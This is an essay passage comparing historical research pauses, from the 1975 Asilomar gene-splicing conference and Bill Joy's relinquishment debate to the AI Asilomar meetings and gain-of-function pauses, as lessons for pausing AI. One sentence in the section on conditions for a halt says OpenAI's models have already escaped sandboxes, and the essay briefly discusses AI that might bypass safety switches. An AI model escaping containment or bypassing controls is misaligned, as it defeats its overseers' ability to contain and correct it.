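The technique is called recombinant DNA, or gene splicing. DNA is the molecule that carries an organism's genes, and many bacteria have small spare loops of it called plasmids. A biologist cuts plasmids open with an enzyme and mixes them with DNA cut from another species. Some of the plasmids close again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. The biologist puts these back into bacteria, which copy the foreign piece every time they divide. The altered cell is still almost entirely bacterial. Talbot, an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main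 American funder of medical research, points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) that the insert is usually one gene or less in a cell that has thousands.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had spliced DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. He meant to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a common laboratory bacterium. According to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*, Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, objected because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and SV40 can turn human cells cancerous. If the altered bacteria escaped, they might settle in people's intestines and carry the virus's genes from one person to another. Sydney Brenner, a biologist who helped organise the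 later conference, warned that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

Pollack's call annoyed Berg (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*), but he consulted colleagues and dropped the experiment. The matter might have ended there if gene splicing had stayed difficult, but in June 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could join DNA from any two organisms. The scientists who heard him voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

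The committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In this paper, which became known as the Berg letter, the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, to bacteria that lacked it. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The committee asked scientists only to think carefully before splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

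Time's *DOOMSDAY* observed that scientists had tried nothing like the pause since Szilard's campaign of 1939. Szilard had wanted physicists to continue their work in secret, while Berg's committee publicly asked scientists to stop certain experiments. The physicists failed to maintain secrecy, but biologists everywhere observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg later told the DNA Learning Center, in *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, that the committee had never asked for the whole field to stop. Grace reports that its members kept the list of experiments short partly because they thought other scientists would be more likely to accept it.

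### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Talbot counts 150 participants from 15 countries, not including reporters. A few lawyers and government officials also attended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the start that the meeting would not discuss weapons or the genetic engineering of people.

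The participants had to judge dangers that nobody had measured, and the obvious way to measure them was to do the experiments they had halted. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended, asking how anyone could find out "without taking a minimum of risk". The participants chose containment, which let them experiment behind barriers and adjust the barriers as they learned more. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment.

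| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Makes new organisms, but probably no more harmful than the originals | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Could well make something that causes disease or disrupts nature | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria with a weakened ability to live elsewhere |
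| High | Could do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The new idea was to use weakened bacteria. Biologists could breed a strain that needed nutrients found only in the laboratory, so that if a worker made a mistake, most of the cells that escaped would die. For one grade of weakened strain, the later American rules required that no more than one cell in 100 million keep the inserted DNA going under ordinary conditions outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so at that rate a one-millilitre spill would leave about ten such cells, and a ten-litre spill would leave about 100,000. This helps to explain why the participants put off potentially harmful experiments with more than ten litres of culture. They also put off work with DNA from the most dangerous germs and with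 genes for toxins.

On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, told the scientists what damages they and their universities might owe if someone was harmed. According to Grace, the talk frightened them into producing rules. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus, but the participants insisted on voting and overwhelmingly backed the recommendations. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the Berg letter but then changed his mind, and he voted against the recommendations.

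### Rules that were meant to loosen

The NIH's advisory committee met the day after the conference ended, and the agency issued its guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines named the four levels of physical containment P1 to P4 and defined three grades of biological containment, which relied on progressively weaker strains of *E. coli*. Universities that took NIH money for such research, as most did, had to follow the guidelines, and other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules. Private companies did not have to comply. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have extended the rules to companies, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

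According to Grace, companies followed the guidelines more carefully than most universities because they had more to lose and more money to spend on safety. Universities mostly complied, but in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted using a plasmid before the NIH had certified it, and destroyed the results.

On 22 December 1978 the NIH made the first big revision to its rules, lowering the containment required for most experiments and exempting the least worrying ones. It relied heavily on a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, where specialists in infectious disease agreed that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and would not become dangerous if it received foreign DNA. Biologists were also learning that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so the organisms they made were less unnatural than they had supposed.

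The best-known test of the original fear used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice and infects them at very low doses. An NIH team spliced polyoma's DNA into plasmids and grew them in weakened *E. coli* in a high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, the former centre for germ weapons. They fed the living bacteria to mice or injected them, then looked for antibodies that would show an infection. Bacteria carrying the viral DNA on plasmids infected none of the mice. Some mice became infected when the team injected purified DNA, or bacterial viruses that carried two linked copies of the viral DNA.

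*Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) compared the bare DNA with the whole virus to see how dangerous the DNA was. Injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the virus at starting an infection. A typical infecting dose by injection was between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram, but mice that ate micrograms of it stayed well. This was reassuring about the accident Pollack had imagined, in which the bacteria reached the gut.

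The historian Susan Wright thinks politics shaped these experiments. According to Grist, transcripts of a planning meeting show that scientists rejected a test with known disease germs, although one conceded that it made more scientific sense. Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also says that some test animals developed tumours. Its claim that those results never appeared in a major journal is too strong, since the team published hamster results in *Science* and the *Journal of Virology*. But Wright is right about the choice of experiment. The NIH told the press in 1979 that the whole field was "perfectly safe", which tests of one virus in a feeble strain could not prove. The published results also cannot explain the first revision, which came before them.

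After 1978 the NIH changed the guidelines about every three months, mostly to relax them further, and in August 1982 it issued a simplified version. That October, American regulators approved the first medicine made by gene splicing, human insulin produced in bacteria. Until then, people with diabetes had relied on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle.

The halt itself probably delayed insulin very little, because it lasted seven months and covered only some experiments. The guidelines caused more delay. In 1978 a Harvard team had to travel to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, in England, to try to copy the human insulin gene, and contamination ruined the work. The company Genentech succeeded first by assembling the gene from chemicals, which exempted the company from the strict rules on human DNA.

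### How well founded were the worries?

Grace wrote her study of Asilomar for MIRI in the same year as her study of Szilard. She asked how closely the episode resembled efforts to prepare for advanced AI, whether it had succeeded, and what else people could learn from it. She concluded that recombinant DNA had turned out to be fairly safe, and that the accidents the conference was meant to prevent were close to non-existent.

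The scientists may still have been right to stop. People can reasonably make sacrifices to avoid a catastrophe they think is unlikely, and few of those who urged caution claimed that disaster was probable. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better, and Grace found no strong evidence either way.

She was also unsure whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria proved hardier than their makers had believed. Halving the rate of escapes is also worth much less when a single escape could be catastrophic. If a germ that could destroy civilisation would otherwise escape about once a month, halving that rate would delay the first escape by about a month.

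Grace compared Asilomar with AI on the features that make work on AI risk look unlikely to succeed: the danger is new and hard to reason about, there is little chance to learn from failure, and many precautions are useless if the danger is not real. She found all of these at Asilomar to some degree, though the better laboratory habits that came out of it were worth having even if the danger was not real. She also found two large differences. Leading biologists had raised the alarm themselves, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments already under way, while people worried about AI were preparing for something at least fifteen years off.

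Both differences have shrunk since 2015. Many AI researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and developers now write safety rules for models they are about to release. One of Grace's findings may therefore matter more today. Berg and others noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack, who had been the first to raise concerns, thought he would probably have rationalized them away if the work had been his own.

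### Who was missing from the room

Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the scientists at Asilomar had judged only the experiments they wanted to do and had ignored commercial use or misuse. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist, similarly complained in 1975 that the meeting gave no explicit thought to "broader social or ethical implications", including the eventual engineering of people (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). Organisers also left out specialists in public health and the environment, and almost everyone who set the rules stood to gain if the research went ahead. By many accounts they wanted to act before Congress did.

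Two facts that came out later strengthen this case. Cobb, a historian of genetic engineering, writes that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key splicing technique, and that Berg was horrified to learn of the application a few weeks before the meeting. Cobb adds that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's new secret germ-weapons programme. However, a session on weapons probably would not have exposed them, because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors.

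Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because it was narrow. Scientists could settle how to contain a bacterium by discussing evidence, but they had no special authority on eugenics and no control over germ warfare. A later attempt to copy Asilomar for stem cells failed, and both men think this was because the disputes were not scientific. Berg also credits the many reporters in the room with preventing the impression of a secret deal. Because the scientists had written guidelines instead of a law, the NIH could relax the rules quickly when the danger did not appear.

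In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of the members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The scientists' rules evidently looked reasonable to people with nothing to gain from them. But the board's work is also some evidence that outsiders could have handled the technical question, which weakens the argument for leaving them out.

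For the fiftieth anniversary, in February 2025, the organisers invited a much broader group of 300 people from six continents, including artists, social scientists and campaigners. The participants reached no single conclusion. Instead they drafted "entreaties", or requests for consideration, and the organisers published the 27 that at least a tenth of the participants endorsed. The most detailed was about AI in biotechnology, and others dealt with biological weapons and synthetic cells. Cobb, who attended, noticed that hardly anyone discussed the genetic engineering of human embryos or experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Outside the meeting, CBAN (2025), a Canadian network that campaigns on biotechnology, joined groups from around the world in warning against scientists regulating their own research. Inviting a broader group answered some of Krimsky's complaint, but it sacrificed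 the agreement that had made the first meeting useful.

### Conditions for a halt that ends

The biologists of 1974 worked in a small field whose leading figures knew one another, and the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today. AI research as a whole is a far larger field. Only a few companies can train frontier models, so a halt limited to such training would need only their agreement, but they compete for customers and investors in a way that Berg's colleagues did not.

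Laboratories followed the guidelines because the NIH could cut off their public grants without any new law. No government agency has that power over the main AI developers, which raise their money privately. The threat of legislation and lawsuits also did much to bring about the agreement at Asilomar, and governments could use both threats against AI companies.

The halt was also short, and the biologists had already planned a meeting to decide what came next. A pause in AI can be short as well, and the one proposed in 2023 would have lasted six months. But the biologists could expect to have better safeguards by the end of theirs, because they already knew how to handle dangerous germs and soon saw how to breed weakened bacteria. AI developers have sandboxes, which OpenAI's models have already escaped. The closest equivalent to a weakened strain is a frontier model's need for a lot of compute,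 which limits where a stolen or escaped copy could run, though anyone with enough money can rent compute.

Finally, biologists could measure at least part of the danger by feeding altered bacteria to mice. This is the condition AI comes closest to meeting, since developers can also test for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps people make weapons. But results for the K-12 strain continued to hold for that strain, so the NIH could relax its rules a little further with each new finding. A test of one AI model gives much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, so AI developers have less reason to expect that they can safely loosen their rules over time.

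## 2000–2017: from Bill Joy's call to give up research to AI's own Asilomar meetings

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. Joy (2000) argued that people should give up some lines of research for good, which he called relinquishment. His proposal was more drastic than that of the biologists of 1974, who put off certain experiments but meant to come back to them. Sun's chief executive, Scott McNealy, wrote to the magazine that perhaps everyone needed to spend more time on the issues Joy had raised.

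### What Joy argued

Joy compared the new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. A country that wanted nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had tended to take large programmes. He thought that genetics, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics would need mainly knowledge, so a small group or even one person could use them to kill on a vast scale. Unlike bombs, their products could also copy themselves. An engineered plague would spread, and so might "gray goo", tiny machines that multiply until they have consumed the living world.

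He then considered other options, including settling other planets, which would leave most of humanity behind. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology, proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the planet. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, which he believed the United States had shown was possible when it gave up biological weapons. In his account, the government had realised that these weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so the country would be safer if it never developed them.

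Some of the dangers in Joy's essay require neither an attacker nor an accident. Joy expected that by 2030 people could build computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot. He quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who had killed three people with bombs, about machines that do everything better than people can. In that passage, either people come to depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off, or a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else. Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that in a completely free market, competing robot industries would push the prices of matter, energy and space beyond what humans could afford.

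Joy's premises about rare materials and small groups are irrelevant to this danger, which would come from large companies selling machines that work. An inspector looking for weapons would find nothing wrong. The example of biological weapons therefore supports relinquishment only as protection against misuse and accidents, and even there it supports less than Joy wanted. Nixon gave up weapons but kept defensive research, and the treaty that followed left research lawful, whereas Joy was asking people to limit the pursuit of knowledge.

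Joy admitted that it would be hard to check whether research had been given up, because the civilian and military uses of the new technologies are difficult to separate. Inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to swear an ethical oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy was encouraged by the work on verifying the biological weapons treaty, but fifteen months later the United States rejected the treaty's inspection protocol.

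### Would only the responsible obey?

The philosopher Max More ran the Extropy Institute, a group that hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. He replied in May with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More pointed out that governments had failed to stop nuclear technology from spreading, although it is terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He did not expect six billion people to agree to give up technologies that promised cures and military advantages. He argued that if only conscientious researchers stopped, the most dangerous knowledge would belong to the people least fit to have it. He wanted open societies to speed up and work on defences.

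The nuclear record is better than More acknowledged, because only nine states have the bomb, though about two dozen others could probably build one. But that record does not give Joy much support either, since export controls and inspections depended on scarce material, and his main point was that the new technologies would not need any.

More's warning about disarming the responsible is stronger, though how strong depends on what they give up. The United States lost little by abandoning germ weapons while the Soviet Union was expanding its own programme, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its scientists could develop vaccines without a stockpile of germ bombs. The warning has more force when defenders need what they gave up, as they might if only a powerful AI could stop an attack by another.

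Joy could answer that attackers copy what the leading laboratories discover, so faster research arms them too. Meselson had made a similar argument about germ weapons. Whether Joy is right depends on whether defence can keep up with attack, and neither side offered much evidence on that. Joy simply asserted that the new technologies were too powerful for shields to work in time.

More also thought it morally indefensible to hold back research that might help the billions of people who were ill, hungry or growing old. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and belief requires little sacrifice. He thought Joy had exaggerated the chance that giving up research would succeed and ignored the harm it would do.

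More's most important objection is that partial relinquishment would backfire. A rough calculation shows why this is more damaging to Joy than the objection that relinquishment has practically no chance. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 30%, the low end of an estimate Joy quoted from the philosopher John Leslie, and a campaign for relinquishment has a 1% chance of removing the danger entirely. The campaign would lower the overall risk by 0.3 percentage points, equivalent on average to saving 18 million of the six billion people then alive, so it may be worth trying even though it will almost certainly fail. But a failed campaign might make the world more dangerous if only the careful researchers stop. If failure raises the risk by even a third of a percentage point, the campaign does more harm than good.

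More added that he would prefer the unrestricted search for knowledge even if relinquishment did improve humanity's odds of survival. He was making that choice for everyone else as well as himself, and most people would probably choose to survive.

### Giving up designs instead of fields

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had set off Joy's worries in 1998 when the two met in a hotel bar. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he often defended Joy against people who thought such dangers were impossible, but he and Joy disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil saw nanotechnology as the result of a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry, so there was no single project to halt. He argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leaving it to terrorists and other irresponsible people.

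Ray Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, or giving up only particular designs. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had drafted a guideline against building machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had designed a "broadcast architecture", in which a tiny machine carries no instructions for copying itself and has to get them from a central computer. If the computer stops sending them, the copying stops. The weakened bacteria chosen at Asilomar relied on a similar idea.

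Such designs work well against accidents, because an honest builder wants the safety feature to work, but a terrorist would leave it out. Kurzweil knew this, and added regulation, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance to his list. With these additions, he was asking people to give up some of the same privacy they would lose under Joy's inspections.

Kurzweil, with some embarrassment, also quoted Kaczynski's claim that people can't keep the good parts of technology without the bad. He used it to argue against broad bans, since halting biotechnology would also end work on new medicines. The claim is a problem for narrow bans too, because they require someone to separate the good parts from the bad. Self-replication is distinct enough to write a rule about, but few other dangerous abilities are.

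Kurzweil offered computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, yet he put the damage at well under a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers. He conceded that viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that a deadlier threat would bring a far stronger response. The example is still too favourable, because defenders of computers can learn from each attack, and they can wipe an infected machine and start again. Average past damage is also a poor guide to the risk of a single loss that nobody could recover from.

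### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of tunnel vision. They argued in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), and at greater length in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), that he projected a technology's path but ignored the courts, customers, regulators and protesters who would change it.

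Brown and Duguid's best example was nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat homes and power cars, and as late as 1974 experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Brown and Duguid saw the same thing happening to genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until consumers turned against it. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, and was paying hundreds of millions to deal with crops that StarLink had contaminated.

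They were right that treating technology as a force of its own leads to bad forecasts. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, a later piece in *Technology and Society*, similarly objected that even computer scientists discuss AI as if it were out of control and people could only adapt to it.

But nuclear history also shows that social pressure is an unreliable way to slow a technology. Protests and rising costs slowed the construction of power stations, while the superpowers built tens of thousands of bombs. The public had most influence over a product that companies sold openly and least over secret government work, which was more dangerous. Social pressure does not always reduce harm either, as the German reactor closures showed. The food example has not lasted well. Brown and Duguid quoted a supporter of modified crops who had declared food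 biotechnology "dead", but farmers roughly quadrupled the area planted with such crops over the next two decades.

Another difficulty is that people turned against reactors after visible accidents, and a similar response may come too late for something that multiplies. Brown and Duguid replied that a self-copying organism or machine depends on its surroundings, which people can alter. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly also destroys its own means of spreading. These are good reasons to think that extinction is much harder to cause than Joy implied, but a terrible epidemic is still quite possible.

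Their argument that robots would not displace people has aged worst. They wrote in 2000 that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language or common sense of a five-year-old. At a conference at MIT that year, experts on humanoid robots rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five. Programs that learn from data have since made the claims about learning and language outdated, and much of the reassurance about displacement depended on those claims.

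Joy could also say that his essay was an example of society responding. Brown and Duguid came close to agreeing when they wrote that, by raising the alarm, Malthus had helped prevent the mass starvation he predicted. Their more useful criticism was that Joy's remedies, such as scientists refusing to do dangerous work, looked weak compared with the threat he described. He later suggested stronger ones in *The Washington Post*, including an international body to examine new technologies in public, and stricter liability, backed by insurance, for the companies that develop them.

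### Dyson and the biologists' example

In January 2001 the World Economic Forum invited Joy to debate Freeman Dyson at Davos. Joy was already arguing an extreme case for caution, so to make the debate interesting the organisers asked Dyson to argue an extreme case for freedom. Dyson recounted the exchange two years later in The New York Review of Books. He accepted that biological knowledge could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, but he opposed any censorship of scientific inquiry. He thought Joy had overlooked how well biologists had already dealt with such a danger. They had stopped their gene-splicing experiments, agreed on rules and resumed work, with no serious harm to anyone's health in twenty-five years. In an interview with Web of Stories, Dyson said physicists should have done the same when they learned of fission in 1939.

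Dyson remembered a ten-month halt to all such experiments, but it lasted seven months and covered only some of them. If anything, this helps his case, because it makes the halt less like relinquishment. The good safety record helps him less, because the danger turned out to be slight and the experiments might have gone just as well without the rules. He also judged the physicists harshly. Szilard did ask colleagues to withhold their results, but the French team refused. Even if it had agreed, with war against Germany close, scientists could hardly have trusted German physicists to join a pause.

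Dyson drew the principle behind his view from *Areopagitica*, John Milton's 1644 protest against the licensing of books. Milton wanted the authorities to punish harmful books after they had done damage, not ban them beforehand, and Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment". He knew that nobody can recall an escaped germ, but argued that seventeenth-century books had been dangerous in the same way, since religious quarrels had helped cause wars that devastated England and Germany.

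Joy can reply that those countries recovered, while an extinct species would not. Dyson's own example also weakens his case, because the biologists at Asilomar restricted experiments before anyone had been hurt. He might say that they restrained themselves, whereas Milton objected to state-appointed censors. But a government agency soon made the biologists' rules a condition of its grants, and Dyson admired the result. He and Joy both accepted that some experiments should be off limits, but they disagreed about who should decide and whether a ban should extend to whole areas of knowledge.

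Dyson was more persuasive about the harm of stopping research. During the gene-splicing debate he had written to a biologist that the "starving millions of India" had a stake in the experiments, and that poverty threatened human health more than recombinant DNA did. People who might gain from research seldom take part when scientists discuss stopping it. *Weapons and Hope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarizes Dyson's view as being that nobody can predict the risks or benefits of a new science early on, so scientists should proceed and deal with dangers as they appear. This approach is sensible as long as the first danger to appear is small.

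### AI researchers try Asilomar

In 2009 AI researchers held their own meeting at Asilomar. Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had set up a panel, and AAAI had asked it to consider whether the field needed guidelines for research. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and about twenty other prominent researchers as members. Horvitz (2014) recalled in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that one group studied near-term problems, another more speculative long-term outcomes, and a third law and ethics.

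In August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel's members were generally sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better successors, and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. Members suggested explaining to the public why experts felt comfortable.

Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, later confirmed in the slides for a talk that the organisers had modelled the meeting on the 1975 one. Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that the members saw no great urgency and felt that the warnings, which came from outside the field, were alarmist. In 1975 the warnings had come from the biologists doing the work, who could name the experiments that worried them, whereas the AI panel had no experiment to postpone. Selman added that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds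 within five years, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear reasonably well.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was by then using nuclear history to warn against such reassurance. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get useful power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the chain reaction, within a day by Russell's account. Russell concluded that AI researchers should not rely on human-level AI being impossible, and should treat control as central to their work, much as fusion researchers treat containment.

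The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about his own field, but it is not evidence that a breakthrough is near. Szilard did not know which element would sustain his reaction, and five years passed before anyone discovered fission. Seven years after Rutherford's speech, Langer was promising uranium-powered cars. Within a decade, physicists had underestimated and then overestimated the same technology. This supports Russell's advice to prepare but does not help predict when a breakthrough will happen.

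### From weapons to principles

In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The signatories compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in making chemical or biological weapons. They also repeated part of Joy's argument, warning that autonomous weapons would need no costly or scarce raw materials and would therefore become cheap and common. But they did not ask for limits on AI research, so their proposal was much closer to Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons than to Joy's call to give up research.

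Their comparison relies too much on scientists' attitudes. Most Soviet biologists may also have had no interest in germ weapons, but Biopreparat still recruited tens of thousands of employees. Armies also had little interest in germ weapons, whereas several governments plainly want autonomous ones.

The computer scientist Amnon Eden used the letter to support the broader view that the risk of AI is essentially like that of any powerful technology. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) replied to people who dismissed worries about AI as science fiction. He pointed out that governments restrict trade in nuclear material and that biologists accepted limits on gene splicing, so precautions for AI were not hysterical. He also borrowed the novelist Isaac Asimov's argument that ordinary tools have safeguards too, such as a switch that cuts the power when current leaks.

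Eden's comparison works as a defence of taking the subject seriously but is less convincing as an account of the risk. A safety switch works because an electric drill does not try to bypass it, and Eden reported that researchers thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to control a system more intelligent than its makers. He also stressed that such a system might do harm through indifference to people, which a weapons ban like the one in the open letter would not prevent.

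Like Kurzweil, Eden rejected Joy's solution because a ban would push AI research into private laboratories that nobody monitored. That fear was reasonable when a small team could do leading work on modest equipment. The argument is weaker for frontier models, which need so many chips that a developer would struggle to hide the training.

The Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers back to Asilomar in January 2017, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. They produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Under the principles, among other things, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and systems able to improve themselves should be under strict control. In contrast to the scepticism of 2009, the participants also agreed not to make strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Signatories included Demis Hassabis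 of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

The meeting shared a venue with the biologists' conference but lacked most of what had made that conference effective. The biologists had agreed on specific precautions that the NIH could enforce. The AI principles did not define "strict" control or specify who would check it, and nobody who signed them had to stop doing anything.

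## 2011–2026: later pauses in biology, from bird flu to mirror life

Unlike the AI researchers who met in 2017, biologists stopped several kinds of experiment between 2011 and 2026, including some they badly wanted to do. These halts are the best recent evidence on whether research can be stopped.

### Bird flu and a halt among colleagues

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Flu researchers disagreed about whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to find out whether an H5N1 pandemic was possible and which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials.

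An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. That January, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed that for 60 days they would not try to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals or experiment further with the ferret viruses. The pause ended up lasting a year. Researchers went on testing wild strains and developing vaccines, so The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* is too broad when it describes the pause as a moratorium on H5N1 research.

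The signatories had promised only a temporary pause, and they kept that promise. They ended the pause in January 2013, except in countries such as the United States that had not yet set rules for the work. In August, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others announced plans for similar experiments on another bird flu, H7N9.

Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had funded the research, argued in 2012 that its benefits outweighed its risks because a pandemic was more likely to start in nature. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, objects that nobody had weighed the benefits against the risks beforehand. He adds that the work did nothing to predict the coronavirus pandemic that followed. His first objection is stronger, because the experiments concerned only H5N1, which might still cause a pandemic. Health agencies do check new H5N1 samples for worrying changes, but nobody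 has shown that these checks have prevented an outbreak.

### The American funding pause

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain-of-function research gives a germ a new or stronger ability. The NIH's definition, given in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, covered only work that made these viruses cause worse disease or spread better among mammals through droplets in the air. Officials asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. Kawaoka told NPR in *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) that he would start no new projects and would consult the NIH about those under way. The pause first affected 21 projects, and the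 NIH later let about half of them continue.

The administration wanted time to weigh the risks, but experts disagreed widely about them. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, estimated in 2014 that a laboratory working on a virulent, transmissible flu virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a pandemic. Multiplying this by a death toll of between 20 million and more than a billion, they calculated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did such work. Fouchier replied with figures for his own laboratory that implied one pandemic in about 33 billion years. Neither side had a record of such accidents on which to base its estimates.

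In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and had a panel review risky projects one at a time. The panel approved flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018, but the public learned of the approvals only when *Science* reported them in February 2019.

Even during the pause, which research it covered depended largely on who interpreted the definition. The NIH was funding work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American group, EcoHealth Alliance, and decided in 2016 that the pause did not cover it. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that mice infected with an altered virus in one experiment had unexpectedly become sicker, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed that it had reported the result late. The viruses studied were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID to have become it. But the episode exposed a weakness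 in any rule about dangerous results, because officials have to apply it before anyone knows the result.

### From a pause to a ban

The Biden administration wrote a broader review policy in 2024, and universities prepared to start following it on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In the order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he accused the Biden administration of too little oversight.

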